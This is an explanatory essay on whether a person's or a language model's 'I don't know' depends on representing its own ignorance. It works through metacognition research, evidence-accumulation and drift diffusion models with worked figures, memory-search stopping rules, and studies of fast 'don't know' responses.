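# Does saying "I don't know" require representing one's own ignorance?

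## The question and the distinctions it needs

Psychologists use the word metacognition for the ways people keep track of their own thinking, such as how sure they are of an answer, whether a forgotten name will come back, or whether they know something at all. The simplest report of this kind is "I don't know". A woman asked for a stranger's telephone number will say "I don't know" within a second. Her sentence is about herself, since it says that she lacks knowledge, but this doesn't imply that she had an internal state about herself before she spoke. Philosophers, psychologists and, more recently, language model researchers disagree about whether such reports depend on a state of that sort.

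Four different things could be true of the woman:

1. She lacks the answer. Her memory holds no number for this person.
2. Some internal signal varies with her lacking it. What happens in her brain on hearing the question differs from what happens when someone asks for her own number.
3. That signal controls what she says. Had it been different, she would have gone on searching, or named a number.
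4. She represents herself as not knowing. Some state in her has the content *I do not know this number*.

The claim about self-representation is much the strongest, and none of the others brings it along.

A person can lack an answer without registering that lack in any way, as when a man confidently recites a wrong number. The psychologist Josef Perner, whose argument appears in the review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, distinguishes being in a state from knowing that one is in it.

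Signals that vary with ignorance are also common, because most processes run differently when they fail. *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing* reports a related experiment in which people rated how much control they had over an event. Their ratings shifted with the amount of sensory noise. Two models could produce that pattern, and only one required people to estimate their own noise. A rating can also vary with noise because the noise has already affected the cues that go into it.

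A state can vary with a system's ignorance and control what the system says without representing that ignorance. Suppose a library's search program prints "no results" whenever its list of matches is empty. The empty list varies with whether the catalogue lacks the book, and it causes the message, but we need not suppose that the program represents its own knowledge. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, make the same point about brains: attention controls perception, yet no one thinks that attention is a thought about perceiving. They hold that whether a state is higher-order depends on its content. *The left-hand line is longer* is a first-order thought, while *I am uncertain whether the left-hand line is longer* is a higher-order one.

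A signal that tracks ignorance and steers speech may, in a thin sense, represent something close to ignorance. Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014), in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, describe a group of visual neurons whose average firing rate represents the length of a line. The spread of firing rates across the group carries information about how reliable that estimate is. If the brain uses the spread to decide how much weight to give the estimate, they count the spread as a metacognitive representation. That seems fair, but its content is roughly *this estimate is unreliable*, which refers to neither the perceiver nor knowledge. In this report, "representation of ignorance" will mean something richer, an internal state whose content is that the system itself does not know something. The standard human example is the thought *I do not know this*, which is also a metarepresentation,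 a representation of a mental state as a mental state.

### Two hypotheses and one between them

The representation hypothesis holds that a report of "I don't know" causally depends on a representation of ignorance. If the woman lacked that representation but her memory and her search were unchanged, she would not say "I don't know", or would say it only by accident. *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task* includes an everyday version of this hypothesis, that people sometimes decline to answer because they know that they do not know.

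According to the first-order hypothesis, a report of uncertainty can come directly from the same signals that select an answer, without any state about the system's own knowledge. For example, a question that asks for a number starts a search for evidence. If no number gets enough support in the time available, that failure triggers the words "I don't know."

The representation hypothesis is a claim about what such reports require, so a single well-established report without the representation would refute it in its general form. The first-order hypothesis is only a claim about what is possible, so evidence that people often think about their own ignorance would not count against it.

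The monitoring hypothesis, as one can call it, lies between these two. On this view, a signal tracks how a search or judgement is going and guides the decision to continue, answer or stop. A creature may have such a signal without having a concept of knowledge. Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, calls this procedural metacognition. Its cues include how many candidate answers a question brings up, how soon the process gets going and how long it takes. These cues produce a feeling, something like *this is difficult*, which guides action. The woman's quick reply would then depend on a signal about her search as well as on the search itself, but it would not require a thought about herself.

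The philosopher Peter Carruthers is the best-known defender of first-order readings. In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, he reduces the strategy in the memory case to a rule that doesn't mention remembering, roughly: take the test only if X was on the screen, otherwise decline. The philosopher Joëlle Proust defends the monitoring hypothesis. Nicholas Shea and his co-authors divide metacognition into an automatic "system 1" kind, which they find in many animals, and a "system 2" kind, which makes metacognitive information available for verbal report and which they think is likely unique to humans. In *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (2017), Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw treat confidence as an inference about one's own decision process, drawn from evidence partly separate from the evidence behind the decision.

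Fleming and Daw call their model "second-order" because the variable behind the choice is distinct from the variable behind the confidence. Carruthers and Williams use "higher-order" to describe what a state is about. A system could run the computation that Fleming and Daw describe without having a concept of knowledge. A second-order account adds a separate evaluation of the system's own answer or knowledge. Such an evaluation doesn't require the system to represent its own ignorance, so evidence for the evaluation is not yet evidence for that representation.

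### Accumulation, confidence and the feeling of knowing

Evidence accumulation means adding up noisy evidence over time until the total is enough for a response. The psychologist Patrick Rabbitt compared it to votes in a committee, and *Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) takes up the comparison. It can be extended to a committee choosing between two candidates, whose members vote one at a time while a clerk tracks the difference between the counts. That difference is the decision variable, the internal quantity whose value determines the choice. The committee stops as soon as one candidate leads by five votes, and this required lead is the boundary. A well-informed committee reaches it quickly. In a divided committee, the lead fluctuates for a long time, and the wrong person sometimes wins because the early votes happened to favor them. If the required lead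 is lowered to three, the committee decides sooner but makes more mistakes.

If the meeting has a closing time and neither candidate leads by five when it arrives, the clerk announces that there is no decision. The closing time corresponds to the accumulator's deadline, and the announcement corresponds to "I don't know". To make the announcement, the clerk needs to know the count and the time, but doesn't need to judge how ignorant the committee is. Whether human memory works this way is an empirical question, but the idea is not far-fetched, since Yeung and Summerfield describe successful uses of accumulation models for simple perception, economic choices and the retrieval of facts from memory.

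Confidence is an estimate of how likely one's own answer is to be right, or, as Fleming and Daw define it, a degree of belief that the choice made was correct. In the committee, the winner's lead cannot fully account for confidence, because the lead at the moment of decision is always five votes. Confidence also applies to an answer, and the woman with the telephone question has given none. Distrusting a candidate answer is different from having no candidate, though both may lead someone to say "I don't know".

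Animals and infants cannot say how confident they are, so experimenters let them opt out of a trial. In a typical experiment, a monkey judges which of two lines is longer. A correct choice earns a reward, and a wrong one brings a dull wait. The monkey can also touch another symbol on the screen to skip to the next trial, which is called an uncertainty response. In some versions, this response also earns a small, certain reward. Most macaques skip more often as the judgement gets harder, but researchers disagree about why.

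The feeling of knowing is a quick sense, before retrieval, of whether an answer is in memory. The woman presumably has a strong feeling of not knowing. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) found in two experiments that the stronger people's feeling of knowing, the longer they searched before giving up. The feeling may be based on real information, because people who can't retrieve a word can still remember parts of it. Koriat and Lieblich (1974), in *What does a person in a "TOT" state know*, tested 56 people on words that were on the tip of the tongue. Participants could generally detect parts and properties of the missing word, though their success varied greatly between kinds of tip-of-the-tongue state, so lacking an answer is evidently a matter of degree.

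### How a language model comes to produce the words

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as numbers. In a forward pass, the text so far goes once through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives, called activations, into new ones. The last layer produces a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a simple formula converts these scores into probabilities. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the next pass. After "The capital of France is", the token for "Paris" gets a very high logit. After a request for a stranger's telephone number, the tokens that begin "I don't know" may score highest, but we can't tell why from the scores alone. The model may have learned that questions of this form usually get this reply, or there may be an internal signal that no stored answer fits.

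Researchers say a model abstains when it withholds an answer, either in words or by selecting an option provided for that purpose. Verbal confidence is the model's stated estimate, as a number or a phrase, of how likely its answer is to be correct. A model can sound certain while spreading its probability thinly over many answers, so researchers need to measure the logits and the stated confidence separately. The committee analogy is limited here because a single pass has a fixed number of layers, so no search inside it can run longer for a hard question than for an easy one. A model gets extra time only by producing more tokens, as it does when it writes out its reasoning before answering.

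### Observations that could separate the hypotheses

Response times are the most accessible evidence. If people report ignorance only when a deadline expires, their reports should come no earlier than the deadline and later than most successful answers. The woman, however, replies within a second. A defender of the first-order hypothesis can shorten the deadline, or add a boundary for giving up that the search may reach early, but either change makes the model predict a particular spread of response times. The model must also fit the link that Nelson and colleagues found between the feeling of knowing and the length of search. That link settles little on its own, since a strong feeling might prolong a search and a long search might equally strengthen the feeling.

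People also notice their own errors, often at once and without being corrected. Fleming and Daw show that when the same evidence drives both the choice and the confidence, confidence in a choice between two options cannot fall below one half. The evidence that made a person press "right" still favours "right" when she consults it a moment later, so she needs something more to judge that she was probably wrong. A separate evaluation of her answer would be enough. So would further evidence that arrives after the response and shifts the total towards the other option, which was Rabbitt's own explanation. Error detection therefore counts against the simplest first-order model, but not against all first-order models.

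Transfer to new tasks helps test whether an animal has only learned a habit tied to particular stimuli. A monkey might learn to touch the escape symbol whenever it sees a certain shade of grey. If it then uses the symbol sensibly with unfamiliar pictures in an unfamiliar task, a habit tied to the old pictures cannot explain the behaviour, and some internal cue common to both tasks is a better explanation. Shea and colleagues accept that several species respond to such internal cues, but point out that a cue could trigger the response automatically. They propose a harder test, in which seeking a reward succeeds after decisions that were probably wrong and fails after decisions that were probably right. An animal that learned this would be using its confidence signal in a new way.

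Studies of children can test whether the same information reaches both behaviour and speech. In *Young Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others*, children with only partial knowledge showed their uncertainty in their gestures and in whether they chose to inform someone else, but their spoken answers about what they knew diverged sharply from this behaviour. If a single representation of ignorance produced all three, we would expect them to agree more closely.

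Interventions can show whether a signal has any effect, while correlations cannot. If an experimenter changes the signal and the report changes with it, the signal helps to control the report. Language models are unusually convenient for this because a researcher can add a chosen direction to the activations and observe the output, a method called activation steering. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that intervening on a model's confidence signals and on its threshold for answering systematically changed how often it abstained. This is evidence that both help to control abstention, but evidence for a separate evaluation would have to be more selective. The intervention should change whether the model reports ignorance without changing which answer it picks when forced to choose. Even a signal that passed this test might only be an estimate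 of how hard the question is, with no reference to the model answering it.

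## How an accumulator can produce "I don't know"

Psychologists usually write the committee with a closing time as a drift diffusion model, a standard model of quick choices between two options. Suppose someone asks a man whether the Danube is longer than the Rhine (it is). His decision variable, x, is the running balance of evidence in his head. Positive values favour "yes" and negative values favour "no". It starts at 0 and changes according to

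dx = v dt + s dW

Here dt is a very short stretch of time and dx is the change in x over that stretch. The drift, v, is the average rate at which evidence for the correct answer comes in. For this question, v is high for someone who knows a lot about European rivers and 0 for someone who knows nothing about them. The term dW is random noise, drawn anew at each moment from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance dt, and s scales this noise. To simulate the model, a programmer can divide each second into a thousand steps. Each step adds v/1000 to x, plus a random number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.03 times s.

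The man says "yes" if x reaches the boundary at +a and "no" if it reaches the boundary at −a. Yeung and Summerfield point out that the model reproduces the spread of response times found in experiments, with many quick responses and a long tail of slow ones. Modellers add a constant for the time it takes to hear the question and say the answer.

Without a deadline, x eventually reaches one of the boundaries, even when v = 0, so the man always answers. For the model to produce "I don't know", we have to add a rule that he says it if x has reached neither boundary by time T.

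### A worked example

Let a = 1, s = 1 and T = 1, with time in seconds, and suppose the man has no evidence, so v = 0. We want to know how often x stays between the boundaries for the whole second.

Imagine a great many runs of the model, and look only at those that have not yet hit a boundary. Their positions form a hump, highest at 0 and falling to nothing at the boundaries, where runs drop out. After the first moments the hump keeps its shape and shrinks exponentially. The share of runs still inside at time T is very nearly

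(4/π) × exp(−π²s²T / 8a²) = 1.273 × 0.291 = 0.371

This is the first term of the exact solution, which is an infinite series. At T = 1 the next term is smaller than one part in a hundred thousand, so a man with no evidence says "I don't know" on about 37% of trials.

For a man with some evidence there is a shortcut. A run that ends at position x is exp(vx/s² − v²T/2s²) times as likely with drift v as with no drift. Multiplying the hump by this factor and adding up over all the positions between the boundaries gives

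P(don't know) ≈ [π cosh(k) / (k² + π²/4)] × exp(−v²T / 2s²) × exp(−π²s²T / 8a²), with k = va/s²

where cosh(k) is the average of e^k and e^(−k). When v = 2 the three factors are 1.83, 0.135 and 0.291, and their product is 0.072. The better-informed man says "I don't know" on about 7% of trials.

The same reweighting shows that right answers outnumber wrong ones by e^(2k) to 1, no matter when they come. This ratio is enough to fill in a table for several strengths of evidence.

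| Drift v | "I don't know" | Right answer | Wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 37% | 31% | 31% |
| 1 | 25% | 66% | 9% |
| 2 | 7% | 91% | 2% |
| 3 | 1% | 99% | under 1% |

So the man's "I don't know" carries information about his ignorance. Suppose he has v = 0 on half of a questioner's questions and v = 2 on the other half. When she hears "I don't know", the chance that he had no evidence rises from 50% to about 84%, or 37.1 / (37.1 + 7.2). Yet no variable in the model stands for his ignorance. The decision variable is a balance of evidence about two rivers, and the deadline is a time. The drift comes closest to measuring what he knows, but it is a number in the modeller's equation and he can't consult it. As Yeung and Summerfield observe, a person who could read off the quality of the evidence would have no reason to accumulate it. Like the committee's clerk, he can report the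 failure without thinking *I do not know this*.

The first row of the table also shows the model's weakness. With no evidence, the man still answers on 63% of trials, because noise alone carries x to a boundary, and half of those answers are right by luck. People asked for a stranger's telephone number make one up far less often than that. Moving the boundaries out to ±2 helps a good deal, since he then says "I don't know" on 91% of trials with no evidence. But he also says it on 41% of trials with v = 2, and the drift has to rise to 4 before that figure falls back to about 1%. The model separates ignorance from knowledge well only if the difference between them is large compared with the noise.

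Extra time also makes the man with no evidence less likely to say "I don't know", even though he learns nothing from it. With the boundaries at ±1 again and T = 2, he says it on only 11% of trials, because x has had longer to reach a boundary by chance. A defender of the model can reduce this effect by letting accumulated evidence leak away, which keeps x closer to 0 and makes accidental crossings rarer.

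Most versions of the model have no short formula like the one above. Leng, Fengler and colleagues (2026), in *The perils of omitting omissions when modeling evidence accumulation*, define the probability of no response as the part of the response-time distribution beyond the deadline, and train a neural network to estimate it from the model's parameters. They also tested the common practice of discarding trials without a response. They simulated 1,000 trials at a time with a deadline of 1.25 seconds and fitted the model only to the trials with responses. Even when only about 5% of trials had no response, the fits put the boundaries too close together, overestimated the drift, and wrongly suggested that the boundaries had moved inward during the trial. If "I don't know" is what happens at a deadline, a researcher who analyses only the answers will tend to conclude that people are less cautious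 and better informed than they are.

### A deadline in choices between films

Bhatia and Mullett (2016), in *The dynamics of deferred decision*, tested a deadline of this kind on people who could decline to choose. Their 58 participants saw pairs of posters for popular films and picked the film they preferred. Everyone saw the same 100 pairs twice, once in a block where they had to choose and once in a block where they could press a third key if they could not decide. The experiment had no stated or imposed time limit, so any deadline had to come from the participants.

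Participants declined 23% of the choices when they were allowed to. Six never declined, and two declined on more than half the trials. They declined more often when they had rated both films low or had rated them about equally, as one would expect if weak or conflicting evidence slows the approach to a boundary.

If declining means that a deadline has passed, people should decline the pairs that take them longer when they have to choose. Forced choices took 2.58 seconds on average for pairs that the same person declined in the other block, and 1.87 seconds for the rest. A deadline should also cut off the slowest choices, which would lower the average time of those that remain. Choices took 1.52 seconds when people could decline and 2.01 seconds when they could not. Including the declined trials raises the first average to about 1.57 seconds, which is still well below the second, as a deadline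 would imply. Finally, declining should take longer than choosing, and it did, at 1.73 seconds against 1.52.

These results support a link between declining and slow accumulation, but they are weaker evidence for a deadline. Any process that removes the slow trials will make the remaining choices faster, and hard choices may be both slow and unattractive for many reasons. The task was also about taste, and being unable to choose between two films is different from not knowing a fact.

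The comparison between 1.73 and 1.52 seconds is the most specific of the four, but it assumes a fixed deadline, which guarantees that "I don't know" comes later than any answer. In the worked example with v = 0, answers take 0.52 seconds on average and "I don't know" takes 1.00. If the deadline is instead equally likely to arrive at each moment until it does, with an average of two seconds, the man with no evidence says "I don't know" on 35% of trials, nearly the same share as before. But his "I don't know" now takes 0.60 seconds on average, and his answers take 0.76. The order reverses because early deadlines produce early "I don't know" responses, and he has usually answered before a late deadline arrives.

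Response times in the film experiment rule out a fixed deadline, since the times for choosing and for declining each had a standard deviation of about a second and overlapped heavily. Bhatia and Mullett call the fixed deadline "a tremendous simplification" and let it vary in their later analysis. Penn Today's *People More Likely to Defer Making Decisions the Longer They Wait* gives 3.5 seconds as the average point after which a decision becomes unlikely. Most participants who declined must have done so well before that, which makes sense if the deadline varies and most of the deliberations it cuts short are those with early deadlines. If the deadline can vary, whether choosing or declining is faster on average is better evidence of how much the deadline varies than of whether there is one.

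### A search that stops after enough failures

Two boundaries suit a yes-or-no question. A request for a telephone number has millions of possible answers, and it seems more natural to think of repeated attempts to bring one to mind. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and that the person gives up after K failed attempts. Then

P(don't know) = (1 − p)^K

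With K = 5, a person trying to recall a fairly well-learned number, with p = 0.3, says "I don't know" 0.7^5 = 17% of the time. For a number the person has barely learned, with p = 0.02, the figure is 0.98^5 = 90%. Raising K to 10 lowers these figures to 3% and 82% but makes the search longer. So this model, too, produces reports that track ignorance. It leaves out wrong answers, since an attempt either finds the number or finds nothing. Its assumption that attempts are independent is also doubtful, because a cue that has failed once will probably fail again.

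In this model, "I don't know" takes as long as K failed attempts. Five failures of a tenth of a second each would allow a reply after half a second. If failures and successes are about equally quick, "I don't know" will come later than most answers. Its timing doesn't depend on p, so a person should take as long to give up on a number she has never heard as on one she almost remembers, unless attempts fail faster when there is nothing to find.

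Memory researchers have long used stopping rules, mostly because a simulated search would never end without one. Davelaar, Harbison and colleagues (2012), in *Rational Search of Associative Memory*, trace three types to Atkinson and Shiffrin in 1968: an internal time limit, a threshold on the strength of memories, and a counter that ends the search after a set number of events. For decades hardly anyone could tell which rule people use, because experimenters gave participants a fixed time for recall instead of letting them decide when to stop.

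In *On the lawfulness of the decision to terminate memory search*, Harbison, Dougherty and colleagues (2009) changed the procedure so that participants recalled as many words from a list as they could, took as long as they liked, and indicated when they had finished. They measured total time, from the start of recall until the person stopped, and exit latency, the part of that time after the last word recalled. In both experiments, people who recalled more words on a trial spent longer in total but gave up sooner after the last word.

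A rule that ends the search after a set number of total failures can produce this pattern. A fixed time limit can't, because total time would then be the same however many words came to mind. Recalling seven words usually involves a fair number of failures, such as retrieving a word the person has already said. That leaves fewer failures before the search reaches its failure limit, so it ends soon after the seventh word. Of the four rules that Harbison and colleagues simulated, only one predicted the data, and Davelaar and colleagues identify it as the rule based on the total number of failures. Harbison, Davelaar and Dougherty (2008), in *Stopping rules and memory search termination decisions*, had already favoured a rule of this type.

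The evidence is good for recalling lists of words but less direct for "I don't know". A person recalling a list keeps searching after each word, while a person answering a question stops at the first answer. The nearest match to "I don't know" is a trial on which no word comes to mind, but the curves Davelaar and colleagues plot cover only trials with two to seven words. Exit latency is measured from the last word recalled, so it is undefined when no word is recalled.

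Their experiment also shows that the limit can change. In the first block, the 43 participants who contributed data gained 100 points for each correct word and lost 100 for each wrong word and for each second of searching. In the second block, half of them played for gains of 150 and losses of 50, and the other half for gains of 50 and losses of 150. The group with larger losses stopped sooner, both overall and after the last word they recalled, without recalling reliably fewer words. The group with larger gains did not search any longer than before. Davelaar and colleagues suggest that people adjust their stopping only when they are losing.

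To explain the effect of payoffs, they replace the count of failures with a comparison of costs and benefits. Each attempt has a cost, each retrieved word has a benefit, and the search ends once the cost of seeking another word exceeds the relative gain. In simulation, this rule reproduces the same two curves, and raising the cost lowers both. *Optional stopping and the termination of memory retrieval* (Dougherty, Harbison and Davelaar, 2014) reviews the wider set of experiments and likewise treats search as something people end when it is no longer worth the effort. The rule requires tracking how many words have been retrieved and how much the search has cost. Both quantities describe how the person's search has gone, not whether she knows anything.

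### A third accumulator

Another way to get "I don't know" is to enter it as a competitor. Instead of one balance between "yes" and "no", each possible response has its own total,

dxᵢ = vᵢ dt + s dWᵢ

where i stands for "yes", "no" or "don't know". The total that first reaches its boundary determines the response. Bhatia and Mullett describe a model of this type by Busemeyer, Johnson and Jessup from 2006, in which declining to choose is simply one more option. It accounts for two known ways in which the chance to decline alters people's preferences among the remaining options. It doesn't attempt to explain why people decline more often when the options are poor or evenly matched. In their own experiment, Bhatia and Mullett worded the instructions so that participants would not think of the third key as a comparable option.

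A third accumulator differs from a deadline only when its rate depends on the question. Suppose its total grows without noise towards a boundary at b, at a steady rate u that is the same for every question. It then reaches the boundary at time b/u on every trial, which is equivalent to a deadline at T = b/u. Adding noise makes that deadline vary from trial to trial.

Response times could show whether it does. If a third accumulator runs at the same average rate for all questions, it can win only by finishing very early when the answers have strong support, but it can also win late when they have none. "Don't know" responses should then be quick on easy questions and slow on hopeless ones. The varying deadline described earlier behaves in the same way, with an average "don't know" time of 0.30 seconds for v = 2 and 0.60 seconds for v = 0. This seems to be the opposite of what happens with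 the woman who replies within a second that she doesn't know a stranger's number. If the question instead provides input to the third accumulator, so that an unfamiliar name raises its rate, hopeless questions can get the fastest replies of all.

A modeller who can choose the third rate freely for each type of question can fit almost any combination of response times and frequencies. The model becomes testable only when something independent, such as a measure of how familiar the question's words are, fixes the rate.

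### Giving up when progress slows

A searcher might also stop because she is getting nowhere. *Disengage When Returns Diminish* (Much and Mutak, June 2026) models this for people taking achievement tests. In earlier models, giving up and finding the solution are competing processes, and the one that finishes first determines the outcome. Much and Mutak object that these models set the moment of giving up independently of any progress, and so treat it as a *deus ex machina*, whereas a test-taker who is getting closer to the solution will usually carry on.

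In their model, the information a person has about the solution after time t is

I(t) = μ(1 − exp(−αt))

It rises quickly at first and then levels off at μ, the most that she can ever work out. The parameter α controls how fast she gets there. She solves the problem when I(t) reaches a threshold c₁. She gives up when the rate of progress, αμ exp(−αt), falls below a second threshold c₂, the slowest progress that she will put up with. On an open question, giving up means giving no response. Setting each expression equal to its threshold gives the two times:

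time to solve = (1/α) ln[μ / (μ − c₁)], and time to give up = (1/α) ln(αμ / c₂)

The shorter time determines the outcome. The table below shows the results for α = 0.4, c₁ = 10 and c₂ = 0.5, with time in arbitrary units.

| Most she can work out (μ) | Time to solve | Time to give up | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 2.7 | 6.2 | solves at 2.7 |
| 10.4 | 8.1 | 5.3 | gives up at 5.3 |
| 9 | never | 4.9 | gives up at 4.9 |
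| 5 | never | 3.5 | gives up at 3.5 |
| 1 | never | 0 | does not start |

The person in the second row would have found the answer if she had searched for another 2.8 units, so her giving up reflects impatience as much as ignorance. In the rows below, she stops sooner when there is less to find, a pattern that neither a fixed deadline nor a plain count of failures would produce. This also fits with Nelson and colleagues, who found that people search longer when they have a stronger feeling of knowing. In the last row, progress is too slow from the start and she gives up at time zero, so the only delay would come from hearing the question and speaking.

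Much and Mutak report that their model fits the accuracy and response times of individual test items well in two data sets. But they built it to separate ability from motivation in test scores, and its basic form counts everyone who gives up as wrong, with no allowance for guessing.

A harder problem is how the searcher could follow the rule. Progress in this model is perfectly smooth within a trial, so its rate is well defined at every instant, including the first. In a drift diffusion model, the evidence fluctuates randomly, and over a short interval the fluctuations are much larger than the drift. A person would have to average over some time before she could tell that her search had slowed, and she could not tell at time zero. An immediate "I don't know" therefore needs some other cue that arrives with the question. Davelaar and Raaijmakers, in *Human Memory Search*, divide a memory search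 into initiation, progression and termination, and a very fast reply may mean that the search never got beyond initiation. The feeling of knowing is an obvious candidate for the cue. Adding it would give the model a signal about how the search is likely to go, which people have according to the monitoring hypothesis.

### Where the models need something from outside

All of these models contain a number that determines how long a person persists, and for the most part the modeller supplies it. Leng and colleagues study tasks in which the experimenter announces the deadline. In *A Retrieved Context Model of Serial Recall and Free Recall*, the chance of stopping rises with each word recalled, at a rate set by two parameters that the modeller can adjust. Outside the laboratory nobody announces a deadline, so the person must set one, and the effect of payoffs on memory search suggests that she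 does so fairly sensibly. Someone looking for a lost object must also decide when to stop. *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance*, a review of research on visual search, describes stopping as a trade-off between saving time and risking a missed target, and reports that larger displays can lead people to give up before they have found it.

A sensible person might not say "I don't know" when time runs out. Bhui (2019) studied choices in which a long delay is itself a sign that the options are close in value. The best policy in such choices is to demand less confidence as time passes, and a model with this policy better predicted the cut-off tails of people's response times. If the boundaries close in far enough before the deadline, x will always reach one of them in time and the person will always answer. A sensible person would say "I don't know" only where a wrong answer is worse than no answer,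 or where they have some other reason to hold back.

Setting a good deadline for memory questions seems to require knowing how long one's own successful searches tend to take. A person could learn this by reflecting on her memory, or by trial and error without ever thinking about her memory. The models take T or K as given and are compatible with either way of learning.

Whether a third accumulator requires her to represent her own ignorance depends on its input. If the input is constant, the accumulator only tracks elapsed time. If the input is the unfamiliarity of a name, it reflects how the name strikes her, and the account can still be first-order. But if the input comes from a separate process that evaluates whether she is likely to know the answer, the account is second-order, even though its equations are the same. A similar question about the source of the signal applies to models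 that derive confidence from the accumulator itself.

The last gap is between failing to reach a threshold and saying "I don't know." In the tasks that Leng and colleagues model, a person who misses the deadline says nothing. *A Cognitive Model of Response Omissions in Distraction Paradigms* also treats missing responses as silence, and finds that a deadline isn't always necessary to produce it. The rate of accumulation varies from trial to trial, and on some trials it may be too low for any response to reach its threshold. Distracted people in such tasks fail to respond, as one would expect if accumulation failed and nothing else happened.

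On a multiple-choice test, the same failure can lead a person to leave a blank or to guess. *A Two-Dimensional Multiple-Choice Model Accounting for Omissions* treats these as two steps. A test-taker's ability determines how likely she is to be in a "don't know" state. If she is in that state, she leaves the question blank with probability 1/(1 + exp(−ξ)), where ξ is a separate trait. A person with ξ = 2 then leaves a blank 88% of the time and a person with ξ = −2 does so 12% of the time, though both are equally ignorant. In this model, being in the "don't know" state just means lacking the answer, and the model does not explain how being in that state changes what a test-taker does.

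For speech, the simplest first-order proposal is that people learn to say "I don't know" when a search fails, much as they learn to say "ouch" when something hurts. But a failed search can also lead a person to say "I can't remember", "give me a minute" or "ask my sister", and in the film experiment the same kind of failure meant "I can't decide". Speakers usually pick a phrase that suits the situation, yet these models describe the same event in every case, a total that has not reached its boundary in time. Something else must therefore determine which phrase they pick. It might be further first-order information, such as fragments of the answer or the kind of question, or it might be a judgement about what one knows.

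## Checking the model against how people say "don't know"

A bare deadline would make every "I don't know" slow, but the woman in the telephone example replies within a second. How unusual such a quick reply is depends on the task, judging by the response times Ackerman (2026) reports in *It's Time to Opt Out*. When people looked for a single word that forms a phrase with each of three others, they took an average of 44.2 seconds to click "I don't know" and 25.6 seconds to submit a solution. On general-knowledge questions with numerical answers, such as the year the French Revolution started, "I don't know" was faster, averaging 16.8 seconds compared with 20.1 for an answer. But people answering these questions had to enter a best guess and rate their confidence before they could click "I don't know", so the 16.8 seconds include the time they took to find a guess that they then withdrew.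 Someone whose mind was blank could presumably have replied much sooner.

A deadline that varies from trial to trial could produce either order, but it is harder to reconcile with a result from visual search. Godwin and Hout (2023), in *Just say 'I don't know'*, had students look for the letter "o" on a screen with 20 clusters of four letters. The letters in each cluster overlapped slightly, moderately or heavily, and half the displays contained an "o". Of the 173 people whose data they kept, 86 could press a key for "I don't know" as well as keys for "present" and "absent". "I don't know" came later than "present" but sooner than "absent" when the overlap was low, and very quickly when it was high.

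If people said "I don't know" at a fixed deadline, it would have been their slowest response. If the deadline varied at random, they would have said it quickly on easy displays and slowly on hopeless ones, the reverse of what was observed. Godwin and Hout suggest that people examine the clusters one at a time, accumulating evidence for or against an "o" in each. In an illegible cluster the total stays flat, and after a while the searcher gives up. If each cluster has a probability q of being illegible, she meets the first illegible one after about 1/q clusters. That is about 20 clusters, the whole display, when q = 0.05, but about two when q = 0.5. She doesn't need a view about herself to respond quickly, but she does need some way to register that the evidence has stalled. Godwin and Hout also mention that people may have judged at first glance that a display was hopeless.

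### A quick check and a closer look

A memory question doesn't involve a hard-to-read screen, so a quick "I don't know" must have another source. The psychologists Sam Glucksberg and Michael McCloskey proposed in 1981 that it comes from finding nothing relevant in memory. *The Rumsfeld Effect* (Hampton, Aina and colleagues, 2012) gives two of their examples. Asked whether Margaret Thatcher used an electric toothbrush, most people would have found nothing relevant and said "don't know" at once. Someone unsure whether Kyiv is in Ukraine will probably remember a few things about the city and consider whether they settle the question before saying that he can't tell.

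Glucksberg and McCloskey concluded that people first make a preliminary search for anything relevant. If they find nothing, they quickly say "don't know". If they find something, they examine it in detail, and say "don't know" more slowly if it doesn't answer the question. Their main evidence, as Hampton and colleagues describe it, was that people took longer to say "don't know" when the experimenters had given them relevant facts that did not answer the question. If people simply stopped searching at a time limit, these facts should make no difference. In the two-stage model, they slow the response because people examine them before saying "don't know".

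The closer look could be an accumulator of the usual kind, with a deadline. The first check could also have a deadline, but a much shorter one. If no relevant fact has come to mind after, say, half a second, the person says "I don't know". So the two-stage model corrects the single-deadline model while keeping the first-order hypothesis.

Klin, Guzmán and Levine (1997), in *Knowing That You Don't Know*, extended this work to stories in six experiments. Suppose someone reads in a story that nobody knows where Anna was born, and reads nothing about whether she has a brother. They should answer "don't know" to a question about either. In certain conditions, readers answered faster when they had read nothing on the subject than when they had read that the answer was unknown, even though the latter gave them the correct response.

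This counts against the idea that a quick "don't know" comes from looking up a stored note that the matter is unknown. Readers had such a note for the explicit questions, and it sometimes slowed them down. The two-stage model explains why, since a sentence about Anna's birthplace is relevant to the question and readers therefore examine it more closely. The result is weaker evidence against the representation hypothesis itself, because the note records what is unknown in the story, while a representation of ignorance would be about the reader.

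### Familiar questions

Klin and her colleagues also found that when the story had said nothing about what was asked, how quickly people said "don't know" was related to how familiar the question was. *Knowing That You Don't Know* connects this with the idea that people make a quick preliminary evaluation of the cue, the words that prompt the search.

This could be because unfamiliar words simply raise the rate of a third accumulator, or because the person treats the unfamiliarity as evidence about her own memory, roughly *I haven't come across this, so I won't know it*.

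Familiarity affects what people do. In *Cue familiarity and 'don't know' responding in episodic memory tasks*, Hanczakowski, Pasek and colleagues (2013) had students rate a long list of words for pleasantness and then learn pairs of unrelated words. Half of the cue words in the pairs had been on the list. At the test, the students saw a cue, tried to recall its partner, and then either chose the partner from three words or said "don't know".

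Rating a word for pleasantness teaches people nothing about its partner, and earlier studies had found that it doesn't help them recall or recognise the partner. But in the first three experiments, students said "don't know" in the choice test on 24%, 33% and 29% of trials with familiar cues, against 30%, 37% and 35% with unfamiliar ones. When they did answer, they were about equally accurate with both. The effect on recall was less clear, and not statistically reliable in the first experiment. Perhaps familiarity makes people more willing to choose a word in front of them, but doesn't help them think of one.

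Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter had reached a similar conclusion in 1992. They argued that the fast, initial feeling of knowing depends on familiarity with the terms of the question, not with the answer. *Knowing we know before we know* describes their task, in which people see math problems, some of them many times, and quickly judge whether they know the answer.

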